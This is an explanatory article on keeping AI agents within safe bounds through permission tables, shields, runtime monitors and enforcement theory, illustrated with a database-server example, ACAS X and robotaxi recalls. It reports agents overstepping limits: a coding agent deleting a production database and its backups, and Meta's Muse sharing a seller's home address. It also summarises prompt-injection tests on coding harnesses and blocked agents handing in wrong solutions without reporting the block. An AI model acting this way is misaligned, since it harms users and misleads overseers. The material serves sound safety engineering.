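# Keeping AI agents within safe bounds in states their designers did not foresee

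## Agents, states and the three ways a state can be unforeseen

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by acting on its surroundings, for example by running commands, sending messages, steering a vehicle or moving a machine. Many current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from a great deal of text and picks the next action by writing it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving among the fields where such agents already work, and notes that their actions there can be irreversible. Designers therefore set bounds on an agent's actions, but they work these out for situations they have thought about. Because agents run for long stretches in places that other people keep changing, they also get into situations that nobody thought about. Methods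 for bounding agents differ a good deal in what happens then.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It observes something (a list of files, a camera image, the reply to its last command), proposes an action, takes it and observes the result. For an LLM agent, an action is usually a tool call, which consists of a program's name and the arguments to run it with. The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what an action will do. A command to delete a folder is harmless only if a copy exists elsewhere, so the existence of a copy is part of the state, even if the agent can't see it. A run is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end.

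Designers cannot write down the whole state, so they write down the part they think matters, together with a transition model, which is their description of which state follows from each action in each state. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual mathematical form, with a set S of states, a set T of tool calls, and a function Δ: S × T → S that gives the next state for each state and call. A policy Π labels every state Allow or Block. S contains only the context relevant to the policy, so it is much smaller than the full state.

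A monitor is a program outside the agent that watches its run and can allow, change or block the next action. In the scheme of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, the monitor holds back the proposed call t in state s, calculates the next state s′ = Δ(s, t), and looks up the label Π(s′). If the label is Block, the call does not run, s remains the recorded state, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else. If the label is Allow, the call runs and s′ becomes the recorded state. Some monitors also give advice when they refuse a call. *MENTOR* (2026), a monitor for tool-using LLM agents, can suggest a call that has to come first or a corrected argument.

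All of this takes place within the designers' description, and the state s′ that the monitor evaluates is a forecast. Keeping s on record after a refusal also assumes that nothing else has changed in the meantime, which is often false of physical systems. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that a monitor cannot halt the environment while it decides.

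### A database server with six live states

One small example will serve throughout. An agent looks after a database server. The server has 3, 2, 1 or 0 units of free disk space, and its old logs (records of past activity) are either copied or uncopied. The agent has three actions:

- "Continue" lets the database go on working and uses one unit of space.
- "Back up" copies the logs and also uses one unit.
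- "Delete logs" restores the free space to 3, after which a new batch of logs is uncopied.

The agent fails if it deletes uncopied logs or if free space reaches 0. Four levels of free space and two log conditions make eight combinations. Two of these have no free space and are already failures, which leaves six live states, few enough for the whole transition model to fit in a table.

| State (free space, logs) | Continue | Back up | Delete logs |
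|---|---|---|---|
| 3, uncopied | 2, uncopied | 2, copied | failure |
| 2, uncopied | 1, uncopied | 1, copied | failure |
| 1, uncopied | failure | failure | failure |
| 3, copied | 2, copied | 2, copied | 3, uncopied |
| 2, copied | 1, copied | 1, copied | 3, uncopied |
| 1, copied | failure | failure | 3, uncopied |

Suppose a run starts with 3 units free and uncopied logs, written (3, uncopied). The agent continues (2, uncopied), backs up (1, copied) and deletes the logs (3, uncopied), which returns it to the starting state. In this model it can repeat the cycle forever. No action leads to (3, copied), because every backup uses a unit and every deletion starts an uncopied batch, so the server can be in that state only at the start of a run.

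### Unforeseen states

The analysed states are those for which designers worked out beforehand which actions are safe. An agent can fall outside that analysis because the state description omits a relevant fact, because nobody examined a particular combination of facts, or because the analysis used an incorrect transition model.

In the case of the missing fact, the description of the server doesn't record where the copies of the logs go. Suppose they go to the same disk, and "delete logs" clears them too. If the agent deletes the logs when 2 units are free and the logs have been copied, it destroys the only records, and a monitor that relies on the table will allow it.

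Something close to this happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in a single call. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same call wiped the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed. The case belongs under this heading if neither the agent nor any check on it had a record that deleting the data would also delete the backups. The outcome suggests this but does not prove it.

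The best-documented driving case dates from March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. The sensors had picked her up in good time, but the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigators' account quoted in Fortune (2019).

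In an unexamined combination, the description includes every relevant fact, but the designers have not considered those facts together. For example, the server's designers might write one rule for a nearly full disk (delete the logs) and another for uncopied logs (back up first), and test each rule separately. With 1 unit free and uncopied logs, both rules apply. Deleting loses the records, and backing up fills the disk. With six states, someone checking by hand will notice the conflict. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, which is too many to check that way.

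In October 2025 such a combination took down DynamoDB, a large cloud database service, in one region. AWS, the Amazon subsidiary that runs it, traced the outage to a latent race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. The error left an empty entry for the service in DNS, the directory that computers use to find one another. AWS had designed the automation that manages those entries to recover from operational problems, but it failed to repair this one. According to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, which summarizes a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, unusual delays over a lock led a process to install an out-of-date address plan, and a clean-up immediately removed that plan. The designers of such a system would expect delays, old plans and clean-ups, but the order in which these occurred caused the damage.

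Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported a driving case of the same kind to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and also to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. In some encounters, a car stopped for the bus but drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm, because the car's software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it changed the software so that staying stopped takes precedence.

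Waymo does not say in the filing whether anyone had analysed the two duties together, so it is an inference that nobody had. The feature for priority vehicles was also older than the problem, which began only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. A change elsewhere in the system turned a combination that had been harmless, or perhaps just rare, into a real problem.

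The third way a state can be unforeseen is that the designers analysed it but were wrong about what an action does there. Suppose a backup on the server actually uses two units of space. According to the table, taking the action "back up" with 2 units free and uncopied logs leads to 1 unit free and copied logs, but in reality it leaves the disk full.

A monitor may allow an agent to email a document once a tool for redacting personal data has run, because in the monitor's transition model redaction always turns a sensitive document into a clean one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues object that such tools fail at some rate. They show that an engineer can bound this rate by running the tool on N documents with known contents, counting the k failures, and taking the upper end of a confidence interval. By their formula, an engineer who sees no failures in 100 trials can claim, at 95% confidence,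 only that the tool fails less than about 3% of the time, and no finite number of trials can justify the original model's failure rate of zero.

A self-driving car's transition model includes forecasts of what other drivers will do. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled software because of such a forecast. When another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards a Zoox car's path, the car must predict whether it will keep coming or stop. At speeds above 40 mph, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, the car could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" and then be unable to avoid a collision. The description evidently included vehicles in driveways, but the software could wrongly predict what they would do next.

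A missing fact produces wrong forecasts as well, so it is easy to confuse with a wrong transition model. The difference shows in the repair. If a backup always uses two units, the designers can change a number in the table and the table is right again. If "delete logs" sometimes destroys the copies and sometimes leaves them alone, depending on where they are, no single entry is right, and the designers have to add a fact to the description. (Where the outcome is a matter of chance, as with the redaction tool, the right entry is a probability.)

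Real incidents do not always fit these categories neatly. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company blames a wrong ranking of the zone against other freeway hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. Wrong ranking looks like another unexamined combination. Failure to recognise the zone is a separate problem, because an agent can fail to notice that it is in a state even when the description includes that state and the designers analysed it correctly.

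### The operational design domain

Designers in the car industry formally declare where they have done their analysis by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which they built a driving system to function. In the standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces, those conditions include geography, time of day, the environment, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). An ODD for the database server could, for example, specify a single database on a disk that no other program writes to.

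*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for declaring a domain in OpenODD, an industry format. A restrictive definition excludes any condition it does not list, and a permissive one includes it. If nobody thought to list smoke, a smoky street is outside the domain under a restrictive definition but inside it under a permissive one, even though nobody has analysed that condition.

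Companies can restrict a system's domain more quickly than they can analyse the states inside it, as Waymo did after a flood in April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit had detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation while it worked on a final remedy. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

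But an ODD lists conditions, and a single set of conditions covers a vast number of states. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every driving situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real world, the declared domain, and the model of that domain that an AI system learns in training. The model leaves out parts of the declared domain, for instance where training data were sparse.

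The worst of the driving cases above probably fell in a gap of this sort. Uber's vehicle was on the second loop of an established test route, on a dry road under street lights. School buses are also an ordinary sight on city streets. A useful ODD for either company would almost certainly have included these scenes, yet both cars were in unforeseen states. An ODD is meant to declare the analysed states, but it only sets an outer boundary around them.

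Crossing the boundary without noticing is worse still. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that has left its domain without detecting it. If an error then occurs, the vehicle may need luck to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the planned way of bringing itself to safety.

### Four schemes and two questions

Engineers have four main schemes to limit what an agent does. A permission table is a fixed list of the actions the agent may take in each state or class of states, which designers write before deployment or before a task. A simple version is the task-specific list of allowed tools, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts among the typical rules for LLM agents. Runtime verification checks each step of a run against written rules as it happens. A shield uses the transition model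 to block any action after which the agent could no longer avoid failure. When the agent proposes an action, a live risk monitor estimates how likely or how grave the harm would be.

All of them depend on something people prepared earlier. Even the live risk monitor needs a method of estimating risk that people developed beforehand. So it matters whether any fixed set of actions, analysed in advance and found safe, can cover the states an agent actually reaches. If none can, designers still have to decide what the monitor should do when it has no action that anybody has reason to think safe.

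## Tables of permitted actions worked out in advance

The most direct way to make a permission table is to go through the transition model and keep every action whose next state is not a failure. For the database server, that gives:

| State (free space, logs) | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 3, uncopied | continue, back up |
| 2, uncopied | continue, back up |
| 1, uncopied | none |
| 3, copied | continue, back up, delete logs |
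| 2, copied | continue, back up, delete logs |
| 1, copied | delete logs |

Six states and three actions make 18 pairs, and the table permits 11 of them. To enforce the table during a run, a monitor only has to find the row for the current state and check whether the proposed action is there.

The row for 1 unit free and uncopied logs is empty. All three actions fail there, so the table is right to permit nothing. But the agent is still in that state and the table offers no way out. The table also lets the agent get there, because "continue" with 2 units free and uncopied logs is not itself a failure. (Preventing that step takes a monitor that looks further ahead, which is what a shield does.)

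### When no row matches

Suppose someone fits a larger disk and the server now has 4 units free. No row covers this state, so the outcome depends on which default the engineers chose. Under default-deny, the monitor refuses any action that isn't listed, so it blocks everything here, even the harmless "continue". Under default-allow, the table lists forbidden actions and the monitor permits all others, so the agent can delete uncopied logs.

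Within the six analysed states, the two kinds of table can give the same answers, since one lists the 11 permitted pairs and the other lists the 7 forbidden ones. They differ only for states and actions that nobody has analysed. If the agent gets a new tool for compressing logs, a default-deny monitor blocks it in every state until someone works out which states should permit it, while a default-allow monitor permits it in every state until someone notices a problem.

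Default-deny is the safer choice whenever refusing an action does no harm. But it treats an empty row, where somebody checked every action and found that each one fails, the same as a missing row, where nobody checked and some action may be safe. Engineers would want to know which one the agent has run into, because a missing row needs more analysis and an empty one may need a different server.

### ACAS X

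A far larger table is central to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration designed to replace the older TCAS. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical instruction, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". There are 16 of these advisories, plus "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need do nothing. The system aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

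Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied run 13, a development version of the system. Its designers describe an encounter by seven quantities, each with a limited number of values: the difference in altitude (45 values), the vertical speed of each aircraft (25 each), the horizontal distance (101), the relative horizontal speed (187), the angle of approach (37), and the previous advisory together with whether the pilot seems to be following it (33). The values are closer together where the danger is greater. For example, the altitude values are 50 feet apart when the aircraft are within 400 feet of each other vertically, and 4,000 feet apart at the largest differences.

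The designers then compute a score for every advisory in every state. Their transition model gives probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. In its standard form, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the advisories a′ available there. R is an immediate reward or penalty. A near collision carries a large penalty, and issuing an advisory carries a small one, because needless advisories disturb pilots. The score of an advisory now therefore depends on the best scores obtainable a moment later. Dynamic programming is the method of filling in such a table by reusing the scores of later states to compute those of earlier ones, which avoids tracing every possible future separately.

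The seven quantities have 648,591,384,375 combinations. The system needs much less storage because it splits the table in two, with 698,819 points in one part and 38,053,125 in the other. In flight, it estimates the current state from its sensors, averages the scores of the nearest grid points (giving closer points more weight), and picks the advisory with the highest result. It also computes further scores during the flight to correct for facts that the table omits, such as how near the ground is.

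The table contains preferences as well as permissions, and an encounter that falls between grid points still gets an answer, though not necessarily one that anybody has examined. Jeannin and colleagues illustrate how blending the values at a cell's corners can make an advisory come out best in the middle of the cell when it is best at none of the corners, which an engineer would miss by inspecting only the stored points.

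To check the advice, the researchers separately worked out the region in which each advisory is safe. For a climb advisory, they took the lowest path the aircraft could follow while complying. This path curves while the aircraft gathers vertical speed, then continues in a straight line at the advised rate. An intruder is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet from that path horizontally or more than 100 feet below it. Using a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs), they proved that if the intruder is in the safe region and the pilot obeys the advisory, no near collision can follow. The proof assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly and that the intruder flies in a straight line.

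They then compared these regions with the table's advice at all 648 billion grid points. Assuming a pilot takes 3 seconds to react, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), where the table's advisory fell outside its safe region but a different advisory would have been safe. At the other 97.7% of points, either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory would have been.

In one of the counterexamples, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would have passed each other in altitude well before they met horizontally. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the development team began improving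 them.

The 2.3% figure makes the table look worse than it was, because the first analysis assumed the pilot would follow each advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for later corrections, and counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot reacts. That is at most 0.14% of the grid, and some of those states may also be harmless, because the safety test is conservative. However, both studies assume perfect sensors, and neither checks the states between grid points. A later study, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), models the encounter as a game with two decision-makers instead of one, since two well-meaning pilots can still interfere with each other.

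The same comparison found 11 to 14 billion states, around 2% of the grid, where no advisory met the conditions. The test's caution probably explains some of these too, but others are real. If two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre, no advisory that a pilot could fly will keep them apart. ACAS X still has to give the pilot some answer in these empty rows, and its scores at least rank the advisories.

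### The case for a fixed table

The researchers could check ACAS X this way because its table is fixed in advance. For the 2016 comparison, a cluster of ten computers went through all the combinations in about eight days, and every aircraft with that version of the table would carry the same scores. A system that reasons afresh in each encounter has no comparable table to inspect. A colleague can review a small table, such as the server's, in a few minutes and will find the empty row before the agent reaches it.

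A table is also fast, because the lengthy reasoning is done beforehand. It is predictable, because the same action in the same state always gets the same answer, whatever reasons the agent gives. After an accident, engineers can find the entry responsible and correct it, and the correction stays in place.

None of this holds unless a program outside the agent enforces the table. Many software teams put their rules in a text file for the agent to read. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested one such file, 278 words long, on four coding agents, and placed a gate (a simple filter with no language model) in front of a mock service that some of them had to use. An agent tried something forbidden in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, and the rules file was present in two of those 5. The gate stopped all 11 forbidden requests. These numbers are small, but the gate's record is clear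 enough. An error in the test script prevented Dhuri from measuring whether the file changed the agents' behaviour at most of the boundaries.

The file also contained two rules that conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to add a certain safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. Three of the agents followed the task, but Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, followed the safeguard rule, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. An enforced table can also contain contradictions, but the person who writes the program has to decide in advance which entry takes precedence.

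### Allow, ask and deny lists

Coding agents act largely through the shell, the text interface through which a computer runs commands. Because the number of possible commands is unlimited, rules match patterns, usually the first word or words of a command. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, studied 40 harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and carry out its tool calls. An allow-list names commands that may run or may skip confirmation. Depending on the product, a command that matches nothing is blocked or goes to a person for approval. A deny-list names dangerous commands and lets the rest through. Many products combine the two with an "ask" list of commands that always need a person's approval.

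A command can match several lists, so the order in which the program checks them matters. Suppose the server's owner allows every command that starts with "logs" but denies "logs delete". A program that checks the allow-list first will run the deletion, and one that checks the deny-list first will refuse it. If the program checks deny, then ask, then allow, the strictest matching rule applies, so a broad permission can never override a narrow prohibition. However, this order also prevents the owner from making a narrow exception to a broad prohibition.

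More importantly, these rules usually depend only on the action, while the tables above also take the state into account. None of the server's three actions is safe in all six live states. "Continue" and "back up" each fail in two of them and "delete logs" fails in three, so an allow-list of actions that are safe everywhere would be empty. To be useful, the list has to include actions that sometimes fail, or else the monitor has to ask a person, who can supply the missing information about the state by looking at the disk and seeing whether the logs have been copied.

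Approving each action by hand is tedious, and people write rules to avoid it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used the company's coding agent from the command line had written an allow-rule for the shell. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so a rule like that permits nearly anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one with practically no limits. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

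Apart from rules, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell. Those who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action as the agent proposes it. The company therefore had a reason to make manual permissions look bad. But the figures on rules come from settings, not from anyone's judgment of quality, so a different motive would probably not change them much. In the new mode, users' rules still apply before the classifier, but the program ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

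A case from September 2026 shows what a broad permission can allow outside programming. Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), the agent accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. The buyer turned up late at night, and the agent messaged him from Robb's account to say Robb was there.

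Robb learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave the agent access to his Marketplace profile, which stored his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Sellers ordinarily give a buyer the address once they have agreed to a sale and are at home. In the server's terms, Robb had permitted this action in every state, though he would have agreed to it only in some.

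Lists that stay the same in every state still do some good. Zhu and colleagues gave six coding harnesses, all running the same language model, 23 programming tasks containing planted misleading or malicious material, and ran 2,500 trials with individual protections on or off. With automatic approval switched on, the share of trials in which the planted attack succeeded rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. Allow-lists for commands reduced the attacks' effects but also slightly reduced the legitimate work the agents completed. Deny-lists also reduced the attacks' effects, and the agents completed somewhat more work. Zhu and colleagues warn that a permitted command can still lead to a forbidden result. The list restricts which commands the agent can run, and different commands can have the same effect.

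### Tables written for each task

If a general table has to be broad to be useful, designers can instead write a new one for each task. An agent that has to produce a report on disk use needs no permission to delete anything, even if it will need that permission tomorrow. Microsoft has announced such a scheme, called Dynamic Permissions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*, an agent gets only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only for as long as the task requires. The permissions can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. Organisation-wide policies set an outer limit, so an agent cannot obtain authority that its user lacks, and higher-impact actions can require a person's verified approval.

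A table of permitted actions is an improvement on "always allow". If Robb's permission had covered only one agreed sale, it would not have extended to a deal he hadn't seen. The person writing the table also knows what the agent is supposed to do, which makes it easier to leave out other actions.

A task can pass through many states, and a permission that is right at the start may be wrong by the middle. Say a server has 1 unit of free space, its logs have been copied, and the owner asks the agent to make room. The table for this task correctly permits "delete logs". The agent deletes them, which leaves 3 units free and a new, uncopied batch of logs. If the permission lasts until the task ends, it also allows a second deletion, which destroys the only records. An expiry date helps only if it comes before the state changes. To be safe, the owner would have to permit only a single deletion,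 or make the permission depend on whether the logs have been copied, which again requires the full table with rows for each state.

Tables for short tasks are also harder to review. Jeannin and colleagues worked closely with the ACAS X developers and checked the table's advice at every grid point. A table for an afternoon's task will get a few minutes of somebody's attention, or none if a program writes it, so being reviewable is less of an advantage.

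### What strict tables cost

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect by running 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical command-line jobs. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three policies. The first gave the agent full administrator powers, an open network and a disk it could write to anywhere. The second removed only the administrator powers. The third, modelled on a US government catalogue of security controls, also limited the network to an allow-list of addresses and made the disk read-only outside a small working area.

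The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent that hit a limit saw an ordinary error message. The test was therefore harsher than a deployment where the monitor explains its refusals, as some monitors described earlier do.

All 12 agents did worse and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, at 16.0%, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Because each task was run three times, Davidovich and colleagues use these figures to show the spread across agents, not to rank them. They also found that the automatic graders had rejected valid solutions on two tasks, so the true losses are slightly smaller.

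In the two models examined more closely, Luna and Grok 4.5, most of the drop in success rate came with the mildest restriction, the loss of administrator's powers. Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% with that restriction and to 53.9% under the full set of limits. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9% under the full set, though the rise is probably noise. Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that how much a table lowers an agent's success rate depends less on how many things it forbids than on whether it forbids something the agent habitually does.

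Some of the loss was unavoidable. The researchers found a way to complete 82 of the 89 tasks under the strictest policy, but the other seven require an action that it forbids. Those seven are 7.9% of the set, enough to account for all of Grok 4.5's loss but less than half of Claude Sonnet 5's. The rest of the loss came from tasks that were still possible, where the policy blocked the agent's usual method and the agent failed to find another.

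Davidovich and colleagues cite earlier systems that produced single figures of this kind. Progent enforces privilege rules on an agent's tool calls, and its developers report that agents stayed about as useful as before. CaMeL enforces a fixed security policy and used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Results from a single policy can't show how the drawbacks grow as the policy tightens. *Permission Denied* does show this, but it doesn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

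It also recorded that, in the additional failures, the blocked agents mostly kept trying until time ran out or handed in a wrong solution. They could instead have stopped early and reported the problem, so that a person could decide whether to relax the rule.

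## Runtime verification: checking each step against written rules

The owner who let an agent delete the server's logs for the length of a task gave a permission that outlasted the copy it depended on. The owner wanted a rule about order, that logs must be copied before they are deleted. To check such a rule during a run, the monitor needs to store only as much of the run as the rule depends on, not a row for every state of the server.

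### From a rule to an automaton

Before a program can check the rule, someone has to make it exact. For a server that starts with uncopied logs, the agent must back up at least once before its first deletion and at least once between any two deletions. Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A program then turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of modes and changes mode according to the action it reads. (Textbooks call the modes states.) This rule needs three:

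| Mode | Continue | Back up | Delete logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy yet | no copy yet | copy made | violated |
| Copy made | copy made | copy made | no copy yet |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in "no copy yet". The safe cycle of continuing, backing up and deleting moves it to "copy made" and then back to "no copy yet". If the agent then deletes again, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

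During a run, the monitor has seen only the steps taken so far, so it needs a verdict for cases that are still open. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as returning "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "violated" if every possible continuation violates it, and "not yet decided" otherwise. The first two verdicts are final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls a mode with a final verdict a trap, which the automaton can enter but never leave.

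On the server, the modes "no copy yet" and "copy made" both have the verdict "not yet decided". The rule about copies never reaches "satisfied" in a run without a fixed end, because the agent could always delete too early at a later step. By contrast, the first backup permanently satisfies a rule that the agent must make at least one backup, and no step can violate that rule.

A monitor can watch a faultless run for a year and still return "not yet decided". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a refinement that splits this verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", which at least separates a run that has kept the rule so far from one that has yet to do something the rule requires.

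The usual construction for an arbitrary LTL formula runs two automata side by side, one for the rule and one for its negation. The first tracks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule, and the second whether any could still violate it. The verdict is "not yet decided" while both remain possible, and becomes final once one is ruled out. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the size of the monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, on the order of 2^(2^n) for length n. At n = 5 that is about 4 billion modes. This is the worst case, and many rules that people write in practice need only a handful. The monitor is built before the run, after which each check is a single lookup.

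### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A bad prefix is the beginning of a run that will break the rule however it continues. On the server, "continue, delete logs" is a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it starts with a bad prefix. Formally, if P is the set of runs that obey the rule, then every run x outside P has a step n such that the first n actions of x, followed by any continuation y, form a run outside P. A good prefix is a beginning that contains no bad prefix.

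"No deletion before a copy" and "free space never reaches 0" are safety properties. "The agent makes at least one backup" is not, because although an endless run without a backup breaks the rule, the agent could still make one after any step.

The phrase "any continuation" covers every sequence that can be written down, even those the server could never produce. With 1 unit free and uncopied logs, all three actions fail, so the run is bound to fail. But it has not yet broken either safety rule, and we can write down a continuation in which the free space stays at 1 for ever, so the monitor's verdict is still "not yet decided". To detect the problem at this point or earlier, a monitor would have to use the transition model as well as the rules.

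Verification in the narrow sense only reports violations. The automaton processes "delete logs" after the command has run, moves to "violated" and raises an alarm, but the logs are already gone. In enforcement, the monitor looks up each action in the same table before the action runs and blocks any that would lead to "violated". Fewer rules can be enforced this way than can be verified.

### What a monitor can enforce

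*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution, and introduces security automata to specify them. Schneider's monitors can intervene only by halting the program when its next step would break the policy. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, such monitors can enforce only safety properties. For a safety property, whether a run complies depends only on its sequence of actions, and every initial part of a compliant run also complies.

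Suppose a run breaks a rule but contains no bad prefix. At every step, the run so far could still continue in a way that satisfies the rule, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it.

Basin et al. then distinguished the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. If another program also writes to the server's disk, the monitor can record the free space falling but can't stop it. The monitor therefore can't enforce "free space never reaches 0", even though that is still a safety property.

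Halting also blocks some actions that an extra step would make safe. An edit automaton is a monitor that can hold back an action, release it later, or insert one that the program never proposed. If an agent proposes "delete logs" with 3 units free and uncopied logs, an edit automaton can insert "back up" first, and the deletion then does no harm. With 1 unit free, the same insertion fills the disk. The rule about copies still allows it, because the backup comes before the deletion. Someone must therefore have analysed the inserted action in that state too.

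A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that every payment must have a later confirmation. A run with an unconfirmed payment breaks this rule but contains no bad prefix, because the confirmation could always come next. If payments can be delayed, an edit automaton can enforce the rule by keeping each payment in a buffer until its confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never goes out.

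Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied monitors for tool-using agents whose actions cannot be delayed or reversed. Ray's gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. A gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix, meaning a sequence that breaks the rules however it continues. It is transparent if it allows every action unchanged whenever the agent's full sequence of proposals complies with the rules. Ray requires both properties because a gate that blocks everything is sound but useless.

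Ray's theorem concerns any policy that at least one run obeys. A gate can enforce it soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. (The theorem assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world, which is far from true of a car in traffic.)

One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton recognising good prefixes and refuses exactly those actions that would take the automaton into a bad mode. The other half is by contradiction. Suppose some gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run x whose every beginning is also the beginning of some permitted run. Let an agent propose the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in one of the permitted runs, where transparency requires it to allow the next action. It therefore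 allows every action in x, so it isn't sound.

The payment rule illustrates the difficulty. An agent that pays and then confirms has complied, so a transparent gate must let the payment through. But at the moment of payment, the gate can't distinguish this agent from one that will never confirm, and once the money has gone, it can't block the payment. Ray shows that neither substituting another action nor deciding at random solves the problem.

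A designer can turn the rule that a payment must be confirmed into a safety property by adding a deadline, for example that at most ten other actions may come between a payment and its confirmation. After the tenth, a gate can refuse any further action except the confirmation. But if the agent stops there, the payment stays unconfirmed even though no action broke the rule. A deadline in minutes is worse, because the gate can observe time passing but can't prevent it.

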